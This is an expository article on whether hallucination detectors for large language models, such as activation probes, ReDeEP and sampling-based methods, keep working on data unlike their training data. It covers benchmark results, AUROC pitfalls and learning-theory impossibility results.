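# Whether hallucination detectors can work on data unlike their training data: impossible, or not yet achieved

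## What hallucination detection is, and what it means for it to generalise

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities of what could come next. This procedure does not require the text to be true. Researchers call a model's output a hallucination when it is fluent but false, or when the document supplied to the model does not support it. A hallucination detector is any method that scores how likely an output is to be a hallucination. A hospital or law firm could use these scores to withhold doubtful answers or have a person check them.

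Many detectors work fairly well on new examples from the same source as the data their designers used, but real users ask about other things. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) reported in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that every detector they tested fell close to chance on data from a different source. Whether that failure is permanent is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines the question.

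### Two senses of "hallucination"

Some hallucinations are false claims about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Nothing in the question shows that these answers are wrong, so a checker needs a fact from outside the conversation.

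Other hallucinations are claims that a supplied document doesn't support. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers that human annotators marked for errors, one prompt contains a data record for a restaurant in Santa Barbara and asks for an overview based only on that record. In the record, the entry for WiFi is "no", but the model's overview mentions free WiFi. A checker needs only the record to find this error, which would still be a hallucination even if the restaurant had since installed WiFi.

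A statement can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. A summary may add a true fact that the article never mentioned. Most research on summarisation counts this as a hallucination, as Azaria and Mitchell (2023) point out in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* before setting that sense aside to study plain truth and falsehood. Conversely, a summary that faithfully repeats an article's mistake is supported by the article but false.

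The field's terminology is unsettled in other ways too. Many papers distinguish "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from "extrinsic" ones, which for Kalai and colleagues contradict the training data or external reality. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an answer that agrees with the model's training data is not a hallucination even if it is wrong. A model that repeats a popular misconception makes only a factual error, so *HalluLens* does not count TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions, as a hallucination test. If two datasets label the same answer differently, a detector that suits one will score worse on the other, however good its signal.

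### What detectors use as evidence

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets. It sorts detectors by how much access to the model they need: its text alone, its token probabilities, or its internal states.

When only the model's text is available, the usual method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Three attempts at Kalai's birthday produced three different dates, which gives a high hallucination score. But agreement only measures how consistent the answers are, and a model can be consistently wrong. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, when the correct answer is 1. Comparing these ten wrong answers would show far less disagreement than comparing the three dates. Another method is to ask the model how confident it is, but Li and colleagues found this generally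 less reliable than comparing samples.

Detectors of the token-probability kind need only one answer, plus the probability the model gave to each token in it. The standard score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log pᵢ )

where T is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i. Low probabilities push it up. It is an average, though, and Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, explain what that costs. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine with probability 0.95 and one, the crucial date, with probability 0.1. Its perplexity is about 1.32. Put the same shaky date in an answer of fifty tokens and the figure drops to 1.10, close to the 1.05 of an answer with no shaky token at all. Taking only the least likely token avoids this dilution, but then a rare and perfectly correct surname can set off the alarm. Qiao and colleagues compromise by averaging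 over pairs of neighbouring words and keeping the least confident pair. Some detectors combine sampling with probabilities, among them semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread in meaning.

Internal-state detectors use numbers that a model computes while processing text. A detector can use the model's activations, which are thousands of numbers per token at each layer, or its attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Most commercial services do not release these numbers, so these detectors are mainly useful for models whose weights anyone can download.

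### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label. Most later work refers to SAPLMA, a probe that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. The models they used are small and old by present standards, but researchers still use the method.

They first built a set of 6,084 sentences, each labelled true or false. For five topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies), they made true statements from tables of facts, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and false ones by taking the value from another row, such as 34 for hydrogen's atomic number. For a sixth topic, general scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote the sentences and two people checked them.

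Next they ran each sentence through a language model, either OPT-6.7b or Llama 2-7b, and recorded the activations at one chosen layer. Their paper does not specify which token the activations came from. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and found from the code that it was the last token of the sentence. This step produced a labelled row of 4,096 numbers for each sentence.

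Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on these rows. It has successive layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a single output between 0 and 1. Training went through the data five times, moving the output towards 1 for true sentences and towards 0 for false ones. The language model itself did not change. To score a new sentence, the detector runs it through the language model once and feeds the 4,096 numbers from the same layer to the small network. The output is an estimated probability that the sentence is true, so one minus that output serves as a hallucination score.

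To make the test fair, they trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each topic had been held out. Half the sentences were false, so guessing would get 50% right. The probe averaged 83% on Llama 2-7b at its best layer and 71% on OPT-6.7b. Accuracy varied by topic, and for Llama it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. When they retrained the probe with randomly shuffled labels, its accuracy on the training data was 62.5%, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it had learned some real pattern and not just memorised its examples.

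Azaria and Mitchell called the held-out topic out-of-distribution data, but it is a mild case, since five of the six topics came from tables and fixed sentence templates. Servedio and colleagues reproduced the original figures closely, then tested probes on answers that the two models had written to trivia questions. When they retrained the probe on such answers, holding out one quiz website at a time, its accuracy averaged only 56% to 59%, depending on the model and layer. They deliberately made the test hard by keeping only questions that a model got right in about half of ten attempts, so a probe could gain almost nothing by learning which questions are difficult. Even allowing for that, the accuracy was far below the earlier 83%.

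### AUROC, and what it leaves out

A detector's accuracy depends on the score threshold that separates "true" from "hallucinated". Most detector studies use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank hallucinations below correct answers.

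In this example, three hallucinations have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Matching each hallucination with each correct answer gives nine pairs. The table shows in which pairs the hallucination scores higher.

| | Correct: 0.7 | Correct: 0.3 | Correct: 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Hallucination: 0.6 | no | yes | yes |
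| Hallucination: 0.4 | no | yes | yes |

Seven pairs out of nine come out right, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. (A tie would count as half.)

Suppose the detector flags every answer that scores above 0.5. It flags the answers with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and classifies four of the six answers correctly. On another dataset, the same detector gives scores exactly half as large. Their order is the same, so the AUROC is still 7/9. But no score exceeds 0.5, so the detector flags nothing and misses all three hallucinations. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within a dataset, so it stays the same when they all rise or fall together.

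Something close to this happened to SAPLMA. Azaria and Mitchell also tested it on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. The last-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.76, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it labelled only 62% of the sentences correctly, because its truth scores were too high. They used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, about 0.87, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The probe's ranking was usable before this change, but finding the new cut-off required labelled examples from the new data, which may not be available when a detector is in use.

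A detector's score on new data also depends on how common hallucinations are there. *HalluScan* (2026) compared science questions, where 93% of answers were hallucinations, with commonsense questions, where 2.5% were. It measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations caught. Thresholds tuned on domains where hallucinations were frequent scored 0.82 to 0.85 on other such domains, but 0.06 on commonsense questions, where flagging every answer would score about 0.05. *HalluScan* attributes the drop mainly to the difference in frequency, so a low F1 after transfer does not by itself show that the underlying signal has gone.

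A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector is useful either. A detector might catch 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 20% of correct answers. On the science questions, about 98% of the answers it flagged would be hallucinations. On the commonsense questions, with 5 hallucinations among 200 answers, it would flag 43 answers, of which 4 would be hallucinations.

Li and colleagues give an idea of normal scores when training and test examples come from the same dataset, and these scores vary by task and method. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA reached an AUROC of 0.81 on question answering, 0.93 on software tool use and 0.67 on summarisation. More access to the model did not reliably help. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the three families of detectors (those using text, token probabilities and internal states) each averaged 0.66, and scores differed more between individual methods than between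 families.

### What can change between building a detector and using it

Out-of-distribution generalisation means keeping useful accuracy on data from a different source than the training data. (Out-of-distribution detection is the separate task of flagging unusual inputs.) The source can differ in several distinct ways.

The mildest shift is to a new dataset for the same kind of task, such as trivia questions from another website. Even this can make a detector less reliable. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, a master's thesis at Potsdam, explored 130 variants of a probe that weighs a model's layers against one another. The best reached an F1 of 0.82 on one benchmark, but the designs he selected for further testing did not generalise to the other two. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) warns that papers showing success only on new examples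 from related domains can lead readers to expect success across domains. Some results in its own cross-domain tests were below chance.

A new task changes more, because moving from trivia to summaries or computer code alters the length and format of the answer and often what counts as a hallucination. In trivia, a hallucination is a false claim about the world, while in a summary it is a claim that the article doesn't support.

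Generalisation can also mean working on a new language model, and two tests of this are easily confused. The first trains a fresh probe on the new model by the same method, which shows whether the method works on other models. Preiß did this with eight models, and one of his two designs held steady while the other got worse as models grew and the labels became less balanced. The second test, cross-model transfer, uses a detector built on one model to judge the answers of another. This is much harder for a probe because activations from two models have no shared coordinates, and the new model may not even produce the same number of them.

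Finally, the kind of error may change while everything else stays the same. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, list causes of hallucination that have little in common: the model never learned the fact, its training data were biased, its training rewarded agreeing with the user, or the answer varies arbitrarily with the random seed. Comparing several sampled answers to the same question should catch the arbitrary errors but will tend to miss a bias that produces the same wrong answer every time. Li et al. think any single score is unlikely to detect hallucinations across diverse datasets and models, so they combine several.

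### The question, and three claims that sound alike

The question is whether a detector built on data from one or more sources can keep its AUROC usefully above 0.5 on a new source. The new source must have played no part in building the detector, and no labelled examples from it may be used to retrain or retune the detector. These conditions also apply to training-free detectors. They learn from no labelled examples, but somebody has to choose their settings, and may have chosen them on one dataset.

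People who answer "no" may mean any of three things:

- (a) No detector can succeed under every shift.
- (b) No detector can beat chance by a useful margin under ordinary shifts.
- (c) No detector has done so yet.

Claim (a) is that every detector, however good, fails on some change of data. This is a claim about the worst case, so it could be true even if detectors work well on every change a user is likely to meet. Claim (b) is the one that would matter in practice, because it rules out success on everyday changes, such as from one set of questions to another or from questions to summaries. There is no agreed threshold for a "useful margin". An AUROC of 0.55 means a detector puts 55 pairs in 100 in the right order, which is only slightly better than chance, while 0.75 means it gets 75 right. Claim (c) describes the results so far, and a single good experiment could overturn it.

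If (b) is true, so are (a) and (c). Proving (a) would not establish either of the others, and a long run of failures is evidence for (c) but does not prove (b). A single detector that kept a useful margin across a fair range of ordinary shifts would refute (b) and (c) but not (a). The following sections test all three claims.

These claims are easy to confuse, even within a single paper. In their discussion of limitations, Dubanowska and colleagues make claim (c): they know of no method that generalises, but new ones might, and their result is "not a definite statement on the impossibility of such methods". In their conclusion they go a little further and call current methods based on model internals "unlikely to generalize to unseen data", which is a forecast, though only about existing methods. Preiß cites a stronger argument, by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, that current probing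 techniques cannot succeed for conceptual reasons. That argument still falls short of claim (b), which covers every detector anyone could build, because it concerns only one family of detectors in its present form.

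## The experiments in which detectors fell to chance on new data

The main experimental evidence for claim (c), that no detector has generalised yet, comes from a short paper by Dubanowska and four colleagues at Samsung's AI research centre in Warsaw. They released it in September 2025, and it appeared that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They argued that most of the leading internal-state detector's reported accuracy came from a quirk in its test data. They also found that this detector and four others scored close to chance on data they were not built on.

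### The data and the five detectors

Most of the experiments use *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the restaurant example in the previous section. The researchers gave six language models 2,965 prompts, each containing source material. The prompts cover three tasks: answering an everyday question from three web passages (question answering), condensing a news story (summarisation), and writing an overview of a business from a JSON record of named fields and values (data-to-text). Two annotators read each of the 17,790 answers and marked any words that the source did not support, including details that might well be true. They agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination for 91.8% of answers.

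SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, with reference answers written by people. It has no model answers, so Dubanowska and colleagues generated some and used a larger model, LLaMA-3 70B, to check each one against the reference. The third dataset, Dolly (AC), mixes summarisation, question answering and information extraction tasks in which the source text is accurate.

The answers came from small open models: LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, LLaMA-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini (B stands for billions of parameters). Not every detector was run on every model. Two of the detectors, SAPLMA (the probe from the previous section) and ReDeEP, came from earlier papers. ReDeEP had the best published results on RAGTruth at the time.

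The team built the other three as simpler comparisons. Logistic regression, about the simplest probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses. The last classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Researchers can often interpret individual features, and earlier work had found some that reflect a model's uncertainty.

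### How ReDeEP works

A model with a document in its prompt can draw on the document or on what it learned in training. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, argued that the model hallucinates when it uses the document too little and its stored knowledge too much. Their detector measures how much the model uses each.

ReDeEP measures how much a model uses the document through its attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each answer token and each head, it finds the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention and averages their last-layer activations. The external context score, E, is the cosine similarity between that average and the answer token's last-layer activation. E is high when the text that the head attended to resembles what the model wrote. ReDeEP uses only a few "copying heads", which tend to reproduce the tokens they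 attend to.

Stored knowledge is harder to observe. Earlier research suggests that much of it is in the feed-forward networks, which follow the attention heads in every layer. ReDeEP converts the activations just before and just after a feed-forward network into probabilities for the next token. The parametric knowledge score, P, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of probabilities, a measure of distance that is zero if they are identical. A high P means that the network changed the model's prediction a lot.

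The hallucination score of a token is then:

H = α × ΣP − β × ΣE

P is summed over selected layers, and E over selected copying heads. An answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores. Sun and colleagues also made a version that compares chunks of text instead of single tokens, which is faster and usually a little more accurate.

ReDeEP does not require training a classifier on activations, but someone has to choose the heads, the layers and the weights α and β. Sun and colleagues chose them separately for each dataset and language model. For the token version on LLaMA-3 8B, they used 3 heads, 30 layers and a β of 0.4 on RAGTruth, but 1 head, 1 layer and a β of 0.1 on Dolly, which makes ReDeEP almost a different detector on each dataset. With settings chosen this way, its AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the version and the language model.

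### A high score from the mix of tasks

Those RAGTruth figures pool three tasks, which Dubanowska and colleagues also scored separately. On LLaMA-2 7B, the token version's AUROC was 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data-to-text, but 0.73 for all three together. The pooled AUROC can be higher than that of any single task because it also counts pairs of examples from different tasks.

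LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52% in question answering and 46% in summaries. Niu and colleagues attribute many of the data-to-text errors to inconsistent handling of JSON, especially times and attributes. The task alone is therefore a good predictor of whether an answer is hallucinated. Dubanowska and colleagues built a "naive classifier" that uses only the task, labeling every data-to-text answer "hallucination" and every other answer "correct". Its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.733 and 0.746 for the two versions of ReDeEP.

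The test set contains 150 answers per task. The precision figures in the paper imply that 123 of the data-to-text answers, 52 of the question-answering ones and 51 of the summaries were hallucinations. That makes 226 hallucinations and 224 correct answers, or 50,624 pairs. In 24,231 pairs, the hallucination is a data-to-text answer and the correct answer is not, so the naive classifier gets them right. It gets 2,781 the wrong way round. The other 23,612 are ties, which count half:

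(24,231 + 11,806) / 50,624 = 0.712

Only 27% of these pairs compare two answers from the same task. ReDeEP's scores for the separate tasks imply that it ordered about 55% of the same-task pairs correctly, against about 80% of the pairs that mix tasks. The mixed pairs account for roughly 94% of its margin over chance. ReDeEP may have ordered some of them by real signs of hallucination, but the naive classifier does nearly as well without using any such signs.

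A logistic regression on LLaMA-2 7B's last layer identified the JSON prompts with an AUROC of 1.0, so the activations reveal the task and a detector that reads them could exploit it. This doesn't prove that ReDeEP or SAPLMA relied on the format, but the usual procedure would not have prevented it, because tuning on pooled data favors any setting that separates the tasks. On LLaMA-2 13B, the naive classifier reached 0.81 and ReDeEP 0.82. The problem isn't the dataset itself, and Niu and colleagues had reported their own results task by task.

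### Scores on new data

Dubanowska and colleagues next built detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. This table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-2 7B. The middle column gives each detector's SQuAD score when the team trained or tuned it on SQuAD.

| Detector | RAGTruth, all tasks | Built and tested on SQuAD | Built on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP (token) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
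| SAPLMA | 0.75 | not reported | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Detectors trained on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD. Detectors trained on SQuAD did no better on RAGTruth, and logistic regression scored 0.45 on RAGTruth as a whole. With a different model, LLaMA-3 8B, the highest score for detectors trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD was ReDeEP's 0.59.

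The team also tried a smaller change, from one RAGTruth task to another, which kept the annotators and the language model the same. These are the results for LLaMA-2 7B:

| Training task → test task | Logistic regression | Random forest | Sparse-autoencoder features | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → data-to-text | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Questions → summaries | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
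| Data-to-text → questions | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Data-to-text → summaries | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Summaries → data-to-text | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Same task (average of three) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The highest of the 24 transfer results was SAPLMA's score of 0.65 on data-to-text after training on summaries, compared with 0.53 after training on data-to-text itself. The data-to-text test set has only 27 correct answers, so the standard error on the 0.65 is about 0.05. The score is probably above chance, but the highest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

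ReDeEP has no trained classifier, so the team tested whether its settings transferred between datasets. On LLaMA-3 8B, its AUROC on Dolly was 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50, or chance, with settings chosen on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, its AUROC fell only from 0.75 to 0.72 when the settings were chosen on Dolly instead, but those are pooled scores, and the naive classifier gets just over 0.7 on the same data.

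### How far the result reaches

Several of these detectors scored close to chance even without a change of data. ReDeEP scored 0.52 on SQuAD with settings chosen on SQuAD, so its identical score with settings chosen on RAGTruth is not evidence about transfer. SAPLMA averaged 0.56 within a task and 0.55 across tasks. Logistic regression shows a clearer loss, scoring 0.69 on SQuAD when trained on SQuAD and 0.51 when trained on RAGTruth.

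Part of that loss may come from how the team calculated AUROC. On RAGTruth question answering, the precision and recall of the sparse-autoencoder classifier imply that it flagged 41 of the 52 hallucinations and passed 62 of the 98 correct answers. The average of those two rates is 0.711, the same as the AUROC in the paper. AUROC equals this average when calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. Most of the figures for logistic regression and random forests fit the same pattern.

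An AUROC computed from yes-or-no predictions depends on the threshold. If every score on a new dataset is above the threshold, the detector flags everything and gets 0.5, even if it ranks answers as well as before. The sparse-autoencoder classifier flagged everything or nearly everything in all six of its cross-task tests, which explains its column of 0.50s. These results don't show whether its ranking got worse. The figures for ReDeEP and SAPLMA come from scores, and both were near chance on SQuAD, but neither had done well within single tasks on this model. So the paper has no clear case of a detector that ranked answers well within one task and then lost that ability on new data.

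The labels changed along with the data. RAGTruth's annotators looked for any unsupported detail in answers that were often a paragraph or longer. On SQuAD, a language model decided whether an answer matched a reference. A detector could be good at finding unsupported details and still disagree with the SQuAD labels. The cross-task tests don't have this problem, but their scores were also low.

The experiments also covered a narrow range of methods and models. All five detectors read internal states, and all the language models date from 2023 or 2024. The team did not test detectors that compare several sampled answers, or detectors that use a strong language model to check an answer against its source. The paper's limitations paragraph makes a broader claim, that generalisation is not achieved by "any method we are aware of", though this leaves open the possibility that new methods could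 achieve it.

The second kind has since done well. In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini judge answers from two datasets without training it on either. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.89 on the three RAGTruth tasks and 0.85 on answers to SQuAD 2.0, a later edition of SQuAD. Both datasets are public, so the model may have seen them in its original training. This judge compares an answer with a supplied text, so its success is little evidence that it could detect false claims when no source is available.

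### Guidelines for a fairer test

Dubanowska and colleagues ended with advice for anyone who proposes a detector. They suggest starting from a rigorous definition of hallucination, ideally of one specific kind, and reporting results for each task separately. They then list five practices:

1. Compare the detector with naive classifiers that use only features of the dataset, such as the task.
2. Compare it with simple linear probes.
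3. Train or tune it on one dataset and evaluate it on another, even if it is training-free.
4. Check that it respects logic, since earlier work found that negating sentences could reduce a probe's accuracy to chance.
5. Try to make it point out which part of the answer is wrong.

They knew of no one who had tested a purely activation-based detector on the fifth point. Parchiev and colleagues have now run that test. Their probes on Qwen3-4B reached an AUROC of 0.76 at identifying the hallucinated characters in an answer.

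### Experiments that found the same thing

Earlier researchers had found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward networks were enough to predict its hallucinations. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* fits a classifier to such neurons in one domain and tests it in six. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains (95% confidence interval 0.545 to 0.581), which is only slightly better than chance.

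The paper's conclusion that different domains involve different hallucination neurons is less certain. Its domains include financial sentiment, moral judgement and vulnerable computer code, where a "hallucination" is a wrong classification. The selected neurons also varied within a single domain. Refitting a classifier with a new random seed produced a set of neurons that overlapped with the old one by 0.47 on average (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either), so some of the difference between domains may be noise in the selection.

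Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) worked mainly with LLaMA-3.3 70B. They trained their own probe, DRIFT, which uses changes in activations between layers, on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. Only two of the 30 transfers scored above 0.60. The best score, 0.725, came from training on HaluEval, a collection of hallucinations that ChatGPT was asked to write, and testing on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. Three transfers scored below 0.35, far worse than chance.

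Their RAGTruth results are harder to accept. They write that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on this dataset, even in-distribution, but their table includes scores of 0.78 and 0.39. They used only 500 RAGTruth answers, 400 of them for training. Teams that trained on far more of the dataset got much higher scores.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) retested ReDeEP on TRIVIA+, a new benchmark with longer source texts. With LLaMA-2 7B, ReDeEP's F1 was 0.63 on RAGTruth and 0.54 on TRIVIA+.

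One possible reason for these failures is that hallucinations look different inside the model from one dataset to the next. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) measures the direction in activation space from the average correct answer to the average hallucination. Between datasets, the cosine similarity of these directions was at most 0.154, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Two random directions would average about 0.013. The paper suggests that the datasets may contain different types of hallucination, or may differ in incidental ways, such as prompt templates, formatting and labelling rules. If the differences are incidental, more varied training data might help a good deal.

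### Experiments with better results

Two teams have reported much higher scores for probes on RAGTruth itself. Parchiev and colleagues reached 0.87 to 0.88 on question answering, 0.77 to 0.83 on summaries and 0.85 on data-to-text. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) reported similar scores using logistic regression, which scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on single tasks in the Samsung experiments with LLaMA-2 7B.

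Both teams read the activations of a second model while it processed answers that other models had written. This let Rathmayr and colleagues train one probe on 15,090 answers from all six RAGTruth models, instead of about 2,500 from a single model. In their experiments, averaging activations over the whole answer instead of reading one token raised the AUROC by at least 0.07. An unrestricted probe fitted its training data almost perfectly but scored only 0.79 to 0.85 on the test set. Reducing the activations to 512 dimensions before training the probe raised this to between 0.88 and 0.89. Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic regression read only the last token, which may partly explain its weak scores within tasks.

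Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that pooling the tasks inflates their probe's score. Averaging the three task scores instead lowers their best result from 0.894 to 0.859. But each task score still pools six language models, which hallucinate at very different rates. In data-to-text, the two OpenAI models hallucinated in 27% of their answers and the other four in 89%. Across the whole dataset, flagging every answer from those four models and none from the other two would give an AUROC of about 0.82 on data-to-text and just under 0.7 on the other tasks. A probe that recognised a model's writing style would benefit in the same way. Rathmayr and colleagues also report each language model separately, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92, but those figures pool the tasks.

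Parchiev and colleagues' test on SQuAD 2.0 used one task and one language model, so their probes could not rely on either shortcut. The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.78, while Dubanowska and colleagues' trained classifiers scored between 0.66 and 0.69 on SQuAD with LLaMA-2 7B. The probes did better, but by much less than one would expect from the RAGTruth results.

None of these scores involves a new dataset, but Rathmayr and colleagues also tested their RAGTruth probes on HaluEval without further training. Across four second models, the AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue, and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Knowing how often each RAGTruth task or model produces hallucinations would not directly help on HaluEval.

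HaluEval may be an easy test, however. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got an AUROC of 0.98 on it with a text-similarity measure that uses no model. Answer length is another possible shortcut, since length alone gives 0.71 on RAGTruth's question-answering task. Rathmayr and colleagues showed that length explains little of their probe's ranking on RAGTruth as a whole, but they report no such check for HaluEval. Such shortcuts could explain some of the transfer. Even so, the lowest score was 0.64, on a kind of task where the Samsung team's probes had struggled to reach that level even when the dataset stayed the same.

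## What has been proved about the limits of detection

Experiments can support claim (c), that no detector has generalised yet, but only a proof could show that none ever will. Several theorems set limits on detection, though none proves claim (b), that detectors must fail under ordinary shifts. Some come from research on what a learner can infer from examples of an unknown set, and others from research on classifiers trained on one source of data and used on another.

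### A game with a hidden set of truths

At the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, Karbasi, Montasser, Sous and Velegkas presented a theorem about hallucination detection itself. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, summarizes it as showing that detection is provably impossible if the detector can learn only from correct examples, but becomes possible once experts supply labelled counterexamples. Both results depend on the rules of the particular game in which they were proved.

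The game starts with an infinite numbered list of every possible statement. A "language" is any set of these statements, and each language is a candidate for the set of all truths. The detector receives a numbered collection of candidates. An opponent secretly picks one of them, K, as the real set of truths and shows the detector K's members one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, as long as every member eventually appears. Such a sequence is called an enumeration of K.

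The setup represents the language model under test only as G, the set of all statements the model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K. The detector can check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any of the candidates, and after every example it must judge whether G lies wholly inside K. It succeeds if it is wrong only finitely many times, whatever K, G and order of examples the opponent chooses. Learning theorists call this success "in the limit". There is no deadline for the last mistake, and the detector does not have to identify which mistake is the last.

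In 1967 E. Mark Gold used the same set-up to study language identification, in which the learner has to name K instead of judging a model. Karbasi and colleagues proved that hallucination detection is possible for a collection of candidates exactly when identification is (their Theorem 2.1). Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification is impossible for many collections, so detection is impossible for them too.

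Angluin's condition requires every language L in the collection to have a "tell-tale", a finite set of L's members that does not fit entirely within any smaller candidate contained in L. Once the opponent has shown the whole tell-tale, the learner can settle on L without the risk that the true language is a smaller one inside it. The learner also needs a way to find the tell-tales, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out. Even the regular languages, among the simplest families in computer science, fail the condition.

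Some collections easily meet the tell-tale condition. Let the statements be the positive integers and the candidates be the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on. The number 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, since the only other candidates that contain it are the multiples of 1, 2 and 3, all larger sets. The learner can find K by taking the greatest common divisor of the examples. If K is the multiples of 6 and the opponent shows 24, then 36, then 30, the divisor goes from 24 to 12 to 6 and stays there. A detector can then check G against the multiples of 6.

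### A collection for which detection is impossible

Suppose the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive integers. The set of all positive integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of positive integers with largest member m is contained in the candidate {1, …, m}, which is smaller than the set of all positive integers.

Let G be all the positive integers, so that the model is willing to state any of them. It is free of hallucinations only if K is also all the positive integers. The opponent can defeat any detector as follows:

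1. Show the number 1 over and over. If this went on for ever, K would be {1} and the model would be hallucinating, so a working detector must output "hallucinates" at some point.
2. As soon as it does, switch to showing 2 over and over. The sequence so far is a fair enumeration of {1, 2}, and the model would still be hallucinating, so the detector must output "hallucinates" again.
3. When it does, switch to 3, and carry on in this way.

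If the detector never outputs "hallucinates" again after the opponent reaches some number n, the opponent shows n forever. K is then {1, …, n}, so the model is hallucinating and every later verdict is wrong. Otherwise, the opponent works through all the positive integers, so K is the full set and the model does not hallucinate. But the detector has output "hallucinates" at least once for each number, so it has given infinitely many wrong verdicts.

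The example uses finite sets only for convenience. Adding all the negative integers to every candidate makes them all infinite, and the opponent can use the same strategy with negative numbers mixed in. The altered example also shows that a model can reliably generate true statements even when no detector can reliably identify false ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for every numbered collection of infinite languages, some algorithm eventually produces only new, true statements. Here a generator can do so by producing negative integers that the opponent has not yet shown, since these are true whichever candidate is K. But no detector can reliably judge a model that also produces other numbers.

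### Why detection and identification are equally hard

Identification gives detection because a detector can run the identification method on the examples. After some finite time, the method names K correctly and never changes its answer. After each example, the detector also checks one more statement from the numbered list, and it outputs "hallucinates" if any statement checked so far belongs to G but not to the language currently named. If G lies inside K, no such statement exists once the method has settled on K. If G contains a falsehood, the detector finds it when the check reaches its position on the list.

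Going from detection to identification takes more ingenuity. A learner can discard any candidate that lacks one of the examples, which eventually removes every candidate that does not contain all of K. But a candidate that contains all of K and more will always fit the examples. If K is the multiples of 4, the learner can discard the multiples of 3 at the first example not divisible by 3, but no example will ever rule out the multiples of 1 or of 2.

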